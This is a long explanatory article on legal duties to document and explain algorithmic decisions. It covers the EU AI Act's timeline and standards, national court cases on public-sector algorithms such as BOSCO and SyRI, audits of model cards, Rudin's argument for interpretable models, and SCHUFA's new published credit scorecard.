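In 2026 the EU postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 11, 12, 13 and 25. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the Act gives companies firmer rights to information about a new language model than about a small classifier made for banks.

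The same amendments let small mid-caps use the simplified form for technical documentation that the original Act already offered to small and medium-sized enterprises. Small mid-caps are companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of no more than €150 million. The simplified form reduces costs for smaller firms, but a small lender's system can have as many components as a large bank's, and an auditor will ask the same questions about them.

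Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to specify the details of good documentation. Once the Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The Future of Privacy Forum lists delays in these standards among the reasons for the postponement. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

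A quality management standard helps a provider organise its work, for example by assigning responsibilities and setting procedures for testing and record-keeping. It is less likely to settle whether a credit log must contain every transaction label. European committees have been drafting separate standards on topics such as logging and transparency, which would be more relevant to an auditor.

International standards address some of the same topics. Besides their specification on explainability, ISO and IEC have published ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on managing AI within an organisation, and ISO/IEC 12792 (2025), which classifies the information that different readers may need about an AI system. Companies can choose to follow them, but doing so does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

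The way these standards are developed has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the process more transparent. Technical committees may in practice decide what an auditor finds in a file, so consumer groups and researchers have good reason to want to see how the committees decide.

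### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since 22 January 2026, treats loan screening as a "high-impact" use of AI. Businesses that develop such systems or provide services with them must have a plan for explaining, as far as technically possible, the final result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data. They must also keep documents that show what they did to make the system safe and reliable.

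The Korean statute combines giving reasons to people with keeping records for officials, but it is much less detailed than Annex IV. It does not expressly require a description of how components feed one another, so a lender might explain the scorecard's main criteria without mentioning the classifier. The highest administrative fine is also small, at 30 million won (about US$20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

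China has relied more on registration. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require online services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, such as news feeds and social media, to file information with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm, the field in which the company uses it, a self-assessment report and a description for publication. A lender would not normally have to file its private scoring system, so a refused borrower would have to rely on China's data protection law.

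In 2023 China extended its filing requirement to "deep synthesis", which includes software that generates or alters images, audio and text. Both the services that use this technology and the companies that supply it have to file. A regulator can therefore learn about an important component directly from its maker, while under Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act it would usually have to go through the provider of the finished system. But the Chinese filings describe algorithms and services rather than individual decisions, so they would be little help in reconstructing how a particular decision was made.

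### Paperwork that nobody reads

Critics of documentation duties argue that companies will produce long files that nobody will read. The AI Act gives this argument some support. Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance and have to hand over the technical documentation only if an authority requests it. After the EU published amendments to the Act in July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found that several member states had not yet appointed authorities to supervise AI systems.

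Duties can also encourage statements that look like compliance but contain no useful information. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and found that only 1,394 (0.033%) referred to the Act. Of these, 1,129 made a claim about compliance or responsibility, typically in a sentence or a short paragraph, and most of the claims were about who was responsible rather than how anyone complied. One developer declared a model exempt because it fell below a computing-power threshold, although that threshold comes from non-binding Commission guidelines, not the Act's definition.

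These figures suggest that a rule requiring only a statement about compliance would achieve very little. They are not a compliance rate, because the Act imposes no duties for many items on the platform, and companies may keep legal documents elsewhere.

Supporters can reply that a record can be useful even if few people read it. Investigators seldom open an aircraft's maintenance file until something goes wrong, and by then it is too late to start one. Preparing the record may also help before anyone reads it. The lender has to measure the classifier's accuracy on family transfers before recording it, and its engineers might fix the problem if they see that the figure is 80%.

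Documentation also seems to be better when more people read it. In a study of 7,433 dataset cards that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite, 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Developers may write more for datasets with an audience, or people may prefer datasets that come with documentation. Either way, a file that an authority regularly inspects is likely to be better than one that nobody reads. Lenders are relatively well placed, because the AI Act generally has their systems supervised by the financial authorities that already oversee the lenders.

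### How complete are the records?

Audits of public documentation have found large but uneven gaps. An earlier analysis found that 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had a card. By September 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a card file for 66.4% of models there, though they did not check whether the files contained anything useful. They cite a study that compared 100 model cards with Annex IV and found that the cards usually included technical details but lacked most information on safety and interpretability. A separate study of 11,682 popular dataset cards found that only 3.47% described the source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations.

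This pattern would frustrate an auditor investigating the loan refusal. Such a card might well describe the classifier's architecture, which would not help her much, but omit where its labels came from and its known errors, which could lead her to the cause.

Large companies do not consistently do better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build. It used 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information a company could disclose. The evidence came from the companies' own reports or, for six companies, from the researchers' own searches. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the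 effects of that use.

Part of the fall may come from changes in the test. The researchers revised the indicators, made some of them stricter and added new companies. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

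In the summary, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the indicators for basic model information, such as size, components and architecture. A software firm that built a product on one of these companies' models could not identify the model's main parts from public sources.

The public summaries of training content test the AI Act more directly, because Article 53 makes them compulsory. Blankvoort and colleagues looked for them in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Office could not yet enforce the duty then, and models released before August 2025 did not need a summary until 2027.

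The researchers checked each document against up to 242 questions and calculated two scores, one for transparency and one for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public initiative, scored 93% and 97%. The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. Its answer to a question about public data was that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information, which illustrates how a company can fill in a field without answering the question. Microsoft had not labelled the document as a summary under the Act, so the low scores do not prove a breach.

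Most of these audits covered public documents, many of them voluntary, so they cannot show how good the confidential files for regulators are. Supporters of a legal duty can fairly argue that poor voluntary disclosure is a reason to have one. IBM's score and the Apertus summary also indicate that good documentation is possible.

Even under a legal duty, a provider could leave out choices that shaped its test results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that providers decide partly by their own criteria what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. She is writing about the most advanced general-purpose models, but the same problem could arise with the loan. A lender that never separated family transfers from other payments in its tests could truthfully report 98% accuracy and list no known error. She proposes a public classification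 of such choices, so that companies would have to disclose them but would not be told what to choose. In the sample record, the lender would add which groups it tested, which it did not test and why.

### Suppliers' secrets

A lender cannot document what its supplier refuses to disclose. The software firm may regard its training data and the classifier's design as its main commercial advantage, and the maker of an underlying language model may see its own data and design the same way. Even an openly released model may still lack the necessary documentation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

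The AI Act handles secrecy mainly by giving different readers different amounts of information. Authorities can see the most and must keep it confidential, downstream companies receive what they need to build their systems, and the public gets a summary. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also opened a channel for downstream providers to report problems. A firm could complain there if it did not get the information it was due from a model's maker.

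Commercial pressure may also help. In the transparency index, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as high on average as the others for disclosing the resources behind their models, such as data and computing power. Business customers may demand more information because they have their own legal duties, but with only four such developers, the difference could have other causes. Small lenders would have less influence over a supplier than large banks would.

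The lender can produce much of the sample record without access to the supplier's secrets. It can choose 1,000 transfers whose purpose it knows, run them through the classifier and record the error rate for each type. It can also save the labels for every application and calculate how each label affects the score. The lender could discover on its own that the classifier confuses payments to sisters with payments to creditors, though it would need the supplier to explain why.

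The lender needs the version number more than any other entry, and cannot easily establish it alone. If the supplier hosts the classifier itself and updates it without notice, earlier tests may not apply to current decisions. The lender could rerun its 1,000 transfers every week to detect changes, but a contract requiring notice of each update would be cheaper and more reliable. Giving notice would not reveal how the classifier works, so the supplier could hardly refuse on grounds of secrecy.

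## What public bodies must disclose about their algorithms

A public body can refuse a benefit or a permit only on legal grounds, whereas a private lender can choose its own criteria within credit and discrimination law. The public body normally has to state its reasons, and a court can annul the decision if those reasons are wrong. The court cannot properly review those reasons without knowing which criteria the software applied. Juan Pedro Quintana, a judge of Spain's Supreme Court, therefore considers stating reasons essential for automated administrative decisions. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), a Spanish law article, goes further, arguing that software which settles decisions in advance functions as a regulation and should be as transparent as one.

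The Council of Europe collected reports from 24 member states and found little administrative legislation specifically on automated decisions, partly because data protection law already dominates the field. General principles of administrative law apply instead, so judges have had to work out much of the detail.

### The French rule

France legislated early, adopting Article L.311-3-1 of its code on relations between the public and the administration in 2016. Under the article, an individual decision based on an algorithm must carry a notice saying so, and on request the administration must provide the algorithm's rules and the main features of their application. According to Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *L’ineffectivité du droit d’accès à l’information sur les algorithmes*, the government opposed the compulsory notice, but the Senate insisted on it because people cannot ask about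 an algorithm if nobody has told them it exists. The official data.gouv.fr guide *Les algorithmes publics* notes that the rule also covers decisions about companies and associations.

A decree in the Journal officiel (2017) added Article R.311-3-1-2, which lists what the person can obtain, in an intelligible form:

- the degree and manner in which the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it processed and their sources
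- the parameters and any weights, as applied to the person's situation
- the operations it performed

If the lender in the loan example were a French public body, it would have to tell the applicant in its answer how far the software determined the refusal, that the data came from bank transactions and credit records, that she scored 40 points for debt ratio, and how the system labels transactions, adds points and compares the total with 200. She would then have good grounds to ask which transactions had counted as debts.

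This is close to UNESCO's definition of explainability, but it also specifies who receives the information. The article treats the algorithm as a single process and does not require a breakdown by component, so an administration could start its account at the scorecard and present the debt ratio as data. The administration can also withhold anything that would reveal a secret protected by law.

Stricter rules apply to fully automated decisions. Under Article 47 of the French data protection act, the administration must have enough control over the algorithm to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm was applied to her. Forteza (2018), the bill's rapporteur in the National Assembly, proposed that wording in *Amendement no CL237*. According to Etalab (2020), the government's open data team, a fully automated decision without the notice has been void since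 1 July 2020.

### Secret and self-revising algorithms

On 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, accepted fully automated administrative decisions but set limits on them. An administration cannot base a decision on an algorithm alone if disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal a protected secret.

The other limit is that an administration cannot use an algorithm that can revise its own rules as the sole basis for a decision, unless the administration controls and approves the revisions. This does not seem to rule out all machine learning, since an agency could train a model, test it and then keep it fixed. It would rule out a model that keeps learning from new cases without supervision. A classifier that its supplier retrains without telling the agency would probably be barred too, because nobody in the administration would have approved the new version.

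The Conseil constitutionnel (2020) reviewed Article L.612-3 of the French education code, which governs admission to university. Universities receive applications through a national platform, Parcoursup, and some used their own algorithms to help rank candidates. The law exempted these local algorithms from the general disclosure rule. A rejected candidate could ask for the criteria and the academic reasons for her own rejection, but a students' union could not obtain the algorithms.

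The Council derived a constitutional right of access to administrative documents from the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, but it allowed universities to withhold their algorithms to protect the confidentiality of their selection panels. Each university must instead publish a report after the admissions round, stating the criteria it used and how far it relied on an algorithm. The report can help next year's candidates and anyone studying bias, but it comes too late for a rejected candidate who needs a place that autumn.

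### Teachers' posts in Italy and nitrogen in the Netherlands

Italy's education ministry used software to assign teachers to posts across the country under a 2015 reform. Some teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. When a teachers' union asked for the algorithm, the ministry supplied a description but withheld the source code. In March 2017, a Rome administrative court ordered the ministry to release the code.

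The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on the teachers' assignments themselves in judgment 2270 of April 2019. It held that an algorithm used for administrative decisions must be "knowable", which covers who designed it, how they developed it, how it makes decisions, which priorities it follows and which data it treats as relevant. Besides providing the formula, the administration must explain the legal rule it expresses, so that citizens can understand the rule and judges can review it. The court found the procedure defective because nobody could understand how the software had allocated the posts, so the teachers did not have to identify a particular programming error.

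In December 2019, the same court rejected the argument that suppliers' confidentiality could justify keeping an algorithm secret (judgment 8472/2019). It reasoned that companies supplying tools for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with it. This position is stricter than the case-by-case weighing of trade secrets that the EU's Court of Justice later required under the GDPR. The court added that an algorithm should not be the only basis for a decision and must not discriminate.

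The Dutch case concerned permits for farms and other businesses near protected nature areas. Authorities relied on a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a project would deposit there. Environmental groups that challenged the permits could not fully check the choices and assumptions behind the figures. On 17 May 2017 the Dutch Council of State warned that such software can become a "black box" for people who want to contest a decision, leaving them at a disadvantage in court. It required the authorities to publish their choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and without waiting for a request.

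The Dutch court did not ask for source code. For this kind of calculation, code might be less useful than the assumptions, such as how much ammonia a cow produces in a given type of barn. The ruling also helps people other than the subject of the decision, who are not entitled to an explanation under France's Article R.311-3-1-2. In a permit case, the subject is the farmer, who has no reason to complain.

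### The BOSCO source code

Spain has subsidised electricity bills since 2009, for an estimated 5 million households. FSFE (2026), a European free-software association, recounts that the government tightened the conditions after a court ruling in 2016, and all existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018. A ministry computer program called BOSCO checks whether each applicant qualifies. Errors in its configuration left thousands of vulnerable people without help.

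Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the program's documents in 2018. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) describes the dispute that followed. In February 2019 the national transparency council granted access to the technical specification, the test results and any other documents showing how the program worked. It refused access to the source code, and courts upheld the refusal in 2021 and 2024.

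The lower courts relied partly on intellectual property, although the state itself owned the program. They also worried about security. A ministry official had reported that an attacker could study the code for a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw the defenders do not yet know about. BOSCO was connected to tax and social security databases, and its own data included whether an applicant had a disability or was a victim of gender-based violence. The state's lawyers also argued that publication was unnecessary, because the program was only a tool within an administrative procedure and anyone refused the subsidy could challenge the refusal.

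That argument is weaker than it sounds, because people rarely challenge an error they do not suspect. Someone who reads the code can find the error without waiting for a victim to sue.

On 11 September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code. Civio (2025) reports that the court held that neither security nor intellectual property is an absolute limit on what it treated as a constitutional right to public information. The court had to weigh those interests against the value of disclosure. It accepted that publishing code can make vulnerabilities more serious, but reasoned that publication also encourages administrations to write safer programs and lets outsiders find flaws. At the hearing, Civio had proposed getting access to only the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could check the program against the conditions in the law.

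### What source code reveals

BOSCO's source code is unusually well suited to being checked against the law, because the conditions for the subsidy are in published rules. If the law counts children up to 18 and the program stops at 16, a programmer can find the discrepancy in one line of code. The specification might not show the mistake, which could have been made when someone turned the specification into code.

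Code reveals much less about a model that has learned from data. The code for the lender's transaction classifier would show the type of neural network and perhaps how the engineers trained it. But whether the classifier treats a transfer to a sister as a debt depends on its learned parameters, which developers usually store in a separate file. Even with that file, a reader would have to run the model to find out. The parameters of a simpler model can be easier to interpret. When the French family benefits fund released earlier versions of the model that scores recipients for inspection, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net could read the weight of each variable because the model was a weighted sum.

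Even complete code has three other limits. It does not contain the applicant's data, so it cannot show that the tax office supplied an outdated income figure. The published version may differ from the one that made the decision. Most people also cannot read code, which is why the Italian court wanted an explanation of the legal rule as well. Source code is therefore most useful to organisations like Civio, which can look for errors on behalf of people who would never find them alone.

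### Whether people would game the rules

Agencies also object that people who know the rules will exploit them. This is a weak reason to withhold eligibility conditions, since the law already states them and anyone who meets them is entitled to the benefit. It is a stronger reason to withhold details of software that selects people for fraud inspections. If reporting a change of address late raises a person's score, a fraudster could avoid inspection by reporting it on time. The French family benefits fund gave this kind of reason when it released its older models but withheld the current one.

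The Dutch state used SyRI, a system that combined government data to flag possible fraud. It refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators because people might adjust their behaviour. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because nobody could verify how the system worked. The court did not order the state to publish the model, but it struck down the legal basis for SyRI, so the state could no longer use the system.

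An agency could disclose part of such a model by publishing the variables but not the exact weights. It could also give the current version to an independent auditor and release it to the public once it is out of use. Variables that people cannot easily change, such as age or family size, are hard to game, and these are often the ones that raise concerns about discrimination.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

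Canada and the UK rely more on publication by the agencies themselves. Canada's directive is a binding policy within the federal government. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a common template for public records of algorithmic tools. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024.

| | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Systems that make or support administrative decisions in about 97 federal institutions | Algorithmic tools in the public sector |
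| Published before or during use | An impact assessment and, for systems with greater impact, a peer review or summary | A record of how the organisation uses the tool |
| What the affected person receives | Notice, an explanation of how and why the agency decided, and information on how to challenge the decision | No individual explanation under the standard |
| Who checks | Treasury Board officials oversee compliance | A senior official in the organisation itself |

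The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the Canadian rules apply even if an officer makes the final decision and the software supplies only a score or a summary. If a federal department ran the loan system, an officer's signature would therefore not exempt it. But the guide excludes software that only applies straightforward criteria from a law or regulation. Much of BOSCO might be excluded for that reason, although its errors show that software can misapply even simple criteria.

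The duties depend on a questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions on risks, worth up to 169 points, and 41 on safeguards, worth up to 75. The result places the system on one of four levels. If the department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III, or high impact. With the deduction, it scores 45% and drops to Level II. Departments answer the questions themselves, so overrating their safeguards can reduce their duties. But they must publish the results, so outsiders can dispute the answers.

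Canada's disclosure rules have come to place less emphasis on source code. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to release government-owned custom code, with exceptions for classified data and information exempt from disclosure under access law. The November 2024 draft revision, published in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), removed this duty but kept the government's right to test suppliers' software and let outsiders audit it. The draft also added a duty to document complaints and cases where staff overrule the system, which might reveal more about a faulty classifier than its code would. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 and listed greater transparency among its aims, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

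The UK standard has a different weakness. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026), which compares it with China's compulsory filings, describes UK records as self-declared, without outside review or verification. A senior official in each organisation is responsible for ensuring that its records are accurate and complete. A record might help a journalist discover that a benefits office uses a scoring tool, but it would not show a claimant her own score.

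### Whether agencies comply

The French rule is among the most detailed, and Ducros and colleagues have tested it in practice. In 2023 they sent requests about 14 algorithms used by public and private organisations, from metro turnstiles to a model for detecting tax fraud. Of the six substantive replies they received, five were refusals. The only disclosure came from the public employment service, which released the source code of a system that prioritises jobseekers' emails. Fourteen requests are too few to estimate a compliance rate reliably, but some concerned simple algorithms that should have been easy to explain.

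The researchers then analysed 163 administrative court judgments from June 2022 to August 2024 that cited Article L.311-3-1. Almost all were about welfare benefits, usually an agency's demand for repayment. An argument based on the article succeeded once, in December 2022, when a court in Cergy-Pontoise found a demand to repay housing benefit unlawful because it lacked the notice. The same lawyer represented the claimant in about 90% of the cases, so the judgments are limited evidence about other kinds of decision. They mostly concern the missing notice and hardly ever a refused request for an explanation.

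The courts rejected the argument mainly because an algorithm had only selected the claimant for inspection. An inspector then examined the file and found the overpayment, so in the judges' view the final decision did not rest on the algorithm. This reasoning has some merit, because whether a person owes the money does not depend on why the agency investigated. But without the algorithm's score there might have been no inspection, and the claimant never learns why the agency suspected her. In five judgments, the courts even faulted claimants for failing to prove that the agency had used an algorithm, which only the agency could know.

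France's Defender of Rights, an independent ombudsman, raised similar concerns in a 2024 report on algorithms in public services, published in English as Défenseur des droits (2025). The main problems it identified were the quality of human involvement in partly automated decisions and agencies' compliance with their transparency duties. The report also suggested applying the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in itself. Ducros and colleagues doubt that this reasoning would defeat a repayment demand, because the Court did not treat the score and the bank's refusal as a single decision. They suggest that claimants might do better to challenge the decision to target them.

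Elsewhere it is often hard even to find out which systems exist. Global News (2025) reported that a Canadian official said that year that the federal government had no "full and complete list" of its AI uses. In November 2025 the government launched a register of more than 400 systems in 42 institutions, which it described as an early version. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 entries and found that 86% were for systems used internally. The entries describe technical capabilities but give little information about the discretion of the staff who use the systems, their training or how they deal with uncertain results. An applicant in the refused borrower's position would want this information to judge whether the officer who signed the decision could have changed it.

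In Australia, federal agencies have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025. A year later the news site Region (2026) found that many were hard to locate. The UK had published only 33 transparency records by January 2025, according to a parliamentary committee on public spending. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that an organisation is using AI in a way that affects their rights. It called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator.

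## The view that only readable models should decide

Disclosure rules apply to whatever model an organisation has chosen. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants to restrict that choice. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that decisions with serious consequences should come from models whose calculations people can follow, rather than from opaque models explained afterwards.

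### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand, or one that its owner keeps secret. She describes a post-hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the results of the first. The imitation cannot be perfect, because if it were, the organisation could use the second model and discard the black box. Some explanations must therefore be wrong, and the person reading one cannot tell whether it is. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten.

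An explanation model could match every result of the original model and still give false reasons for them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so an explanation model could reproduce many of the predictions from race alone. The explanation would then be that someone is a risk because he is black, although the original model did not use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in US bail and parole decisions.

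Her other objections are more practical. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current offence, so judges have to allow for it themselves, but a judge who cannot see how the tool works may not know to do this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three inputs, the figure would be about 3%.

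Rudin also complained that the GDPR might accept explanations that were not faithful to the model. The Court of Justice has since partly addressed this by requiring organisations to explain the procedure "actually applied", but it did not tell them which models to use.

### Scorecards, rule lists and trees

A scorecard is a simple kind of additive model, which turns each input into points separately and adds them up:

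score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f can be a curve. For example, a lender might deduct little for a debt ratio of up to 30% and much more above that. A reader can still understand the whole model by looking at one curve at a time.

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the gap between one applicant and the average applicant divides exactly into one part for each input. The refused applicant differs from the average by −30, −20 and −5, which add up to −55, the whole gap between 160 and 215. The lender doesn't need a separate method to estimate these contributions, but it still has to choose whom to compare her with.

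This works only if the inputs do not interact. Suppose the lender deducted another 20 points from anyone who had both late payments and high debts. Those points would come from the combination, so any way of dividing them between the two inputs would be a convention.

A rule list applies the first rule that fits. One of Rudin's examples predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A decision tree also uses conditions, but each answer determines the next question. With either model, the conditions that led to a result are its explanation.

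The list looks like something a person wrote by hand, but a program called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce errors by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses mathematical results to rule out most of them. It solved this problem in under a minute. Older methods add conditions one at a time, and Rudin notes that they might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate.

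### Why a simple model may be accurate enough

The usual objection is that readable models make more mistakes. Rudin answers that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the "Rashomon effect". Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events such as illness or redundancy, which a lender cannot predict from an application form. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the effect to this kind of noise, because many models can come close to the best when none can predict very well.

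The "Rashomon set" contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which at least one model in this set must be simple. If every complex model has a simple one that behaves almost identically (within a distance δ), it is also possible to estimate how many simple models the set contains. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) does this by fitting as many balls of radius δ as possible inside the set, with their centres at least 2δ apart. Each ball contains a simple model, so the set has at least as many accurate simple models as balls, and a larger set has room for more balls.

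The proof depends mostly on this assumption, which may fail for a particular task. The proof also uses "simple" in a mathematical sense. A lower-degree polynomial is simpler than a higher-degree one, but an applicant might not understand either. Rudin therefore says only that a large set "probably" contains readable models.

A lender can roughly estimate the size of the set of equally accurate models by training several very different kinds. If they perform similarly, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the set is probably large and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. Equally accurate models may still give different results for the same applicant, which could give her a reason to contest the decision.

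### Comparisons of accuracy

Rudin supports the theory with results from her own field:

| Task | Readable model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting arrests in Broward County | The three-rule list | COMPAS | Similar rates of both kinds of error |
| Predicting credit default, in a 2018 competition run by the scoring company FICO | An additive model | Black boxes with explanations | No difference in performance |
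| Predicting faults in New York's electrical grid | Models with few inputs | Other algorithms | At most 1% apart on a fixed dataset |

The Florida result is weaker evidence about machine learning than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. The list matched a widely used product, which was not necessarily the best opaque model available. The FICO result is closer to the loan case. The organisers did not expect a readable model to compete, so they asked for a black box and an explanation of it, but they gave a prize to a readable model.

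In New York, readable models helped the team find and correct problems in the data. These corrections improved the predictions considerably, while changing the algorithm made little difference. A comparison on fixed data leaves out this benefit of readability. For example, it would take the transaction classifier's labels as given and ignore what the lender could gain by noticing that some were wrong.

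All three results are from 2018 or earlier and come from projects Rudin worked on. Opaque models for tabular data have improved since, so these figures don't show how much accuracy a lender would give up today. Small differences can also matter. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more wrong predictions, some of which would lead it to refuse people who would have repaid.

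### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA, the German credit agency whose scores the Court of Justice treated as decisions in 2023, has since published a scorecard. It launched the new score on 17 March 2026, according to BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry. The scale runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA calculates the total by adding points for twelve criteria. Five of them account for up to 630 points:

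| Criterion | Points | Full points for |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | No defaults |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | None |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | None or one |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 15 years or more |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 20 years or more |

According to Expatica, a website for people living abroad, the other criteria include how long someone has lived at her current address and the instalment loans she has taken out in the past year.

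The published points let outsiders examine SCHUFA's priorities. SCHUFA states that someone who settled a default two years ago gets 152 points for that criterion, 112 fewer than someone who never defaulted. A person with a new bank account and a new credit card gets 150 fewer points than someone who has had both for decades. A short history can therefore lower a score more than an old default. SCHUFA justifies the card criterion by arguing that only time shows whether people handle the extra credit responsibly. If a default is still unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and only reports the default to the company that asked.

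Before the change, consumers could look up a "basic score", while companies received separate industry scores. Hardly anyone knew exactly how SCHUFA calculated them, according to Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre. That secrecy made them black boxes in Rudin's sense, even if the formulas were simple. The new score also uses fewer criteria, down from about 100 (Hesse, 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*).

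Publishing the points is now only partly voluntary. Since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf, *Schufa*, 2026). Courts are still dealing with complaints about its disclosures. Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four such cases back to Dresden for a new hearing in October, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

The score a consumer sees may not be the one her bank uses. SCHUFA has said that about 25% of the companies that bought its industry scores have switched, and it expects about half of its customers to have done so by the end of 2026. The old industry scores will remain until the end of 2028. In September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA also sells a separate mortgage score with different criteria and weights. Hesse writes that banks request it about 300 times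 a week and that some large customers can buy further data from a pool of 40 criteria.

SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a comment in the trade press, agrees that a bank should not assess a €500,000 mortgage like a €5,000 consumer loan. That is a reason for a second model, but it does not explain why borrowers cannot see how that model works.

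### Readable rules with questionable inputs

People can understand a rule and still find it senseless. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) analysed complaints from March to May 2026. One man who said he had more than €300,000 available and no debts had a score of 695. Another person asked what his flat had to do with his finances. The federation chose striking cases, so they do not show how common such complaints are.

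A 22-year-old objected that SCHUFA was treating the normal circumstances of his age as risks. SCHUFA says age is not a criterion, according to the consumer finance site Biallo, but its points for long-held contracts have a similar effect. Someone who got her first credit card and overdraft at 18 could not earn full points for both until she was 38. People with short histories may default more often, so this does not prove the criteria are poor predictors, but it lets critics ask SCHUFA for the evidence.

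Defenders of readable models can fairly reply that these people knew what to object to. With a secret score, they could have complained only about the total. One man in vzbv's report noticed that SCHUFA had the wrong age for his address. SCHUFA asked for an official certificate, at his own expense, to correct it. The published criterion helped him find the error but did not make it easy to correct.

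Publishing scoring criteria can also change people's behaviour. Rudin argues that gaming is not a problem if the only way to improve a score is to become more creditworthy. SCHUFA's criteria do not always meet that condition. Some people told consumer advisers that they felt they had to avoid switching providers to protect their scores, although a cheaper contract should make it easier to pay their bills.

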